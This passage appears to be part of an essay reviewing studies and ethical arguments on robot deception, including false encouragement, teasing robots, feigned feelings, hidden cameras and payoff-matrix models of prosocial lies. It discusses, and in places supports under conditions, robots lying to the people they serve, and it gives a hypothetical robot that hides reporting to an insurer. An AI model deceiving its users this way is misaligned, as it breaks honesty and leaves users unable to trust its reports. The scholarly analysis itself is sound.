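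Shim and Arkin (2016), in *Other-oriented Robot Deception*, argue that a robot should deceive people only for those people's own benefit, as doctors do when they give placebos. They also cite a fake bus stop outside a German nursing home. Alzheimer's patients who wander off to catch a bus home go there, which helps keep them safe.

To test the idea, Shim and Arkin had 34 older adults, with an average age of 69, sort pills while answering ten memory questions. A NAO robot reacted to their answers with happy or disappointed gestures. For half of the participants, it began making happy gestures at wrong answers after their first few mistakes.

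The deceived participants reported less frustration, less time pressure and less effort. They answered 5.3 questions correctly on average, compared with 6.6 for the others, but this difference could be due to chance. Shim and Arkin see the lower ratings as a sign that people were more engaged, but people may have tried less hard because the robot seemed satisfied.

A patient's mood may matter more than the score, because a frustrated patient who gives up learns nothing. This could justify false encouragement, but the experiment did not measure whether deceived people would keep practising for longer. The participants were undecided about the ethics, and their average agreement that a robot should always be honest was exactly 3 on a scale from 1 to 5.

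### Tricks that people enjoy

Some deception is meant to entertain. Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away several times before handing it over. Kim, El-Helou and colleagues (2025), in *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot*, built a robot arm that does the same with an imitation cone. They recruited 91 people and lost one person's data to an equipment failure. Each participant received the cone once without tricks and once after five tricks, in random order. Nobody had told the participants to expect tricks.

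People found the teasing robot more enjoyable, more engaging and somewhat more competent. They also rated it as less safe, less reliable, less transparent, less ethical and less benevolent. The drops in perceived safety and reliability were at least as large as the gain in enjoyment. People who failed to get the cone felt no less safe than those who succeeded, so losing the game doesn't seem to explain the drop in perceived safety.

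The tricks lasted half as long as the standard routine for some participants and twice as long for others, but the researchers found no differences between these groups' ratings of the teasing robot. This suggests that people lose about the same amount of trust however long the robot deceives them, so a designer might not preserve much trust by shortening the teasing. Using fewer tricks might still help, since even the shortest routine included all five.

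It is unclear how much this loss of trust matters. A robot that keeps pulling a cone away is less reliable at handing things over, so the ratings may reflect what people had just seen rather than a lasting suspicion. Each person also met the robot only once, in a laboratory. The trade may be worthwhile at an ice cream stand, but it would be riskier for a robot that also gives people their medicine.

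### Harm without bad intentions

Shim and Arkin judge a deception by whether it is meant to help the person. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, think intentions are the wrong test. In their view, a robot deceives people if its appearance and behaviour lead them to believe that it cares about them, even if nobody intended it. They compare such robots to dolls in dementia care. Manufacturers made the dolls as toys, but some patients take them for real babies and try to feed them.

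Sharkey and Sharkey argue that deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society. For example, children might not learn the give and take of friendship, and families might visit an older relative less often because a robot seems to be keeping that relative company. People might also let a robot make decisions it is not equipped to make.

Sharkey and Sharkey accept that some robot deception is harmless fun, and that Paro, a robotic seal, can improve the wellbeing of vulnerable people. Melo Cruz and colleagues are therefore wrong to cite them as saying that robot deception is never acceptable. Sharkey and Sharkey want manufacturers to show that their robots are safe, as drug companies must for medicines. Robots for babies, young children and vulnerable older people could be banned by default until there is convincing evidence that they benefit their users.

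A default ban amounts to setting the cost of any single lie so high that no gain to the robot could outweigh it. The designer could lower the cost only after producing evidence. Under such a ban, a care robot would have to stop telling Maria that her husband was on his way until someone had shown that such lies helped patients.

Carli and Najjar (2023), in *Reconsidering Deception in Social Robotics*, object that trying to eliminate all deception could be pointless, because people naturally treat objects as human and become attached to them. This is a good argument against a total ban, but Sharkey and Sharkey don't propose one. It is also much weaker against a ban on spoken lies, because a designer can stop a robot from saying things it has recorded as false, even if people still grow fond of it.

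The demand for evidence is a bigger problem for Sharkey and Sharkey, who admit that the risks to children are speculative, because it would be unethical to leave children with robots for long enough to measure them. The same ethical problem would prevent a manufacturer from proving that long-term use is safe, so a temporary ban could become permanent. Lies to adults who can consent to an experiment are easier to study. A longer version of Shim and Arkin's pill-sorting experiment could test whether false encouragement helps or harms adults.

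### Deception about the robot itself

Danaher's *Robot Betrayal* sorts deceptions into three types by what the robot misleads people about, and Rosero and colleagues wrote one story for each. External state deception is about the outside world, such as where Maria's husband is. Superficial state deception suggests that the robot has a feeling or ability it lacks, such as soreness. Hidden state deception conceals something the robot has, such as a camera.

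Danaher judges robots' lies about the outside world by the same standards as people's. If a nurse may tell Maria that her husband is coming home, so may a robot. He is more lenient about feigned feelings. We can't look into other people's minds, so we judge their feelings by how they behave, and Danaher argues that we should judge robots the same way. If a robot consistently acts as though it cares about someone, that person is entitled to treat its care as genuine.

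Danaher is strictest about robots that hide their abilities. A companion robot invites the kind of trust people place in friends and family, and he considers it a betrayal if the robot secretly works against its user. He therefore wants designers to ask whose purposes a deception serves, because the robot may be acting for its manufacturer or another third party.

Readers of the filming story shared Danaher's view of hidden cameras, but those who read about feigned soreness mostly disapproved of it. Danaher could reply that the story told readers the robot had no feelings, which its co-worker could not see, while his argument is about people who can judge only by the robot's behaviour. He could also say that a robot's complaint would be deceptive even on his account if the rest of its behaviour didn't fit, for instance if it carried couches all the next day without complaint.

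Evidence from people who have spent time with a robot is mixed. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots*, a field study with older adults, 79 percent of the participants interviewed did not find the robot emotionally deceptive. The other 21 percent did, and all of them had medium or high scores for attachment to it. So designers can't assume that people who become attached to a robot are comfortable with its displays of emotion.

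Henrik Skaug Sætra, another critic, rejects Danaher's separation of feigned feelings from hidden abilities. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, a review of experiments in human–robot interaction (HRI) by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, summarizes the objection: people infer what is going on inside a robot from how it behaves, so the two kinds of deception are connected. For example, if a robot laughs at a patient's jokes while reporting the patient's habits to an insurer, the laughter helps to hide the reporting.

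Danaher accepts that a robot can use a genuine signal to conceal something else, but he would say the reporting is wrong, not the laughter. A designer can act on this without settling what a robot feels. The program usually has a record of whether the camera is on and where the data goes, so it can detect a false statement about either. It has no comparable record for checking whether "I care about you" is true. A high penalty for lying about hidden abilities would therefore be easier to enforce than one for feigning feelings.

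### Harm to people outside the conversation

The outcome matrices in Wagner's games have two players, so they leave out any effect on other people. Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that this wider effect deserves more attention. People cooperate because they trust one another, and in the long run deceptive robots could weaken that trust. In the text survey, a third of those who opposed any deception by the robot swimming teacher raised a similar concern, saying that the child might come to distrust robots or teachers.

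Arkin, who helped build some of the first deceptive robots, warns in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* that people may become unable to trust their own devices. He also points out that researchers in this field had no guidelines to follow.

The damage from a lie could add up across many people. Suppose a robot's lie makes a patient 20 points better off, but 5,000 other people hear about it and become slightly less willing to follow honest advice from robots. If each of them loses 0.01 points as a result, the total loss is 50 points. Each person's loss would be too small to notice, and a two-player matrix would not include it.

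People have always told white lies and still trust one another. Danaher observes that flattery and concealment help people get along, and that unrelenting honesty is not a virtue. But one person's white lies affect relatively few people, whereas a manufacturer can install the same lie in thousands of robots. If the lie comes out, people have reason to doubt all of them.

Sætra's concern is reasonable, but it doesn't include a figure that a designer could use. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi found only 16 studies that met their criteria for measuring how people respond to a robot that deceives them. The effects ranged from less trust to more engagement and better performance. Experiments like these can measure changes in the people who take part, but would easily miss a slow change in a whole society.

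### How a white lie can do harm

A robot identifies a prosocial lie from the person's payoffs in its outcome matrix, which the designer chose or the program estimated. The person has no say in these numbers and usually doesn't know that the robot has made a decision on their behalf. Wagner and Arkin (2009) state that their early work focused on the deceiver and not the deceived. That is a serious omission when the robot is supposed to be helping the person it deceives, though it is understandable when the robot is hiding from an enemy.

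The payoffs can also leave out the value of knowing the truth. Suppose a 70-year-old has sorted a week's pills, put one in the wrong compartment, and asks a robot whether everything is right. Wagner's white-lie payoffs give the person +10 for the lie and −10 for the truth, so the robot will lie if it gives any positive weight to the person's points.

But a person who knows about the mistake can correct it. Suppose an uncorrected mistake has a 5 percent chance of causing harm worth −1,000 points, an expected loss of 50 points. The person's payoffs are then as follows.

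| | Robot tells the truth | Robot lies |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasure or disappointment** | −10 | +10 |
| **Expected harm from the mistake** | 0 | −50 |
| **Total** | −10 | −40 |

The robot's words and motive haven't changed, but the lie now leaves the person 30 points worse off than the truth would, so it is no longer prosocial. With these numbers, the lie helps the person only if the chance of harm is below 2 percent.

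As with the patient's badly performed exercise, a lying cost based on harm prevents this mistake only if someone has included the value of the truth in the robot's matrix.

That value can be hard to estimate, because people may care about the truth even when they can't act on it. A 70-year-old playing Connect 4 against a robot may want a real victory, and a fake one would deprive them of that even if they never found out. Respondents may have had this in mind when they said it was patronizing to let the person win.

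The truth may be worth very little to Maria. She can't do anything about her husband's death, and she would probably forget what the robot told her and have to grieve again. This might explain why readers tended to accept the lie to her, while most survey respondents opposed false encouragement for someone sorting pills. The two studies asked different questions, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

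A designer can't learn from surveys of the public how much a particular person values the truth. Participants in these surveys were around 40 on average, and they judged lies told to somebody else. A robot could instead ask its user in advance. For example, a patient might want encouragement during exercises but strict honesty about medicine.

A patient who is asked and agrees to false encouragement may stop believing honest praise too. The patient can limit this doubt by allowing false encouragement only on certain subjects. If the robot has no instructions, a cautious designer could make the cost of lying prohibitive for anything the person can still put right, such as a misplaced pill.
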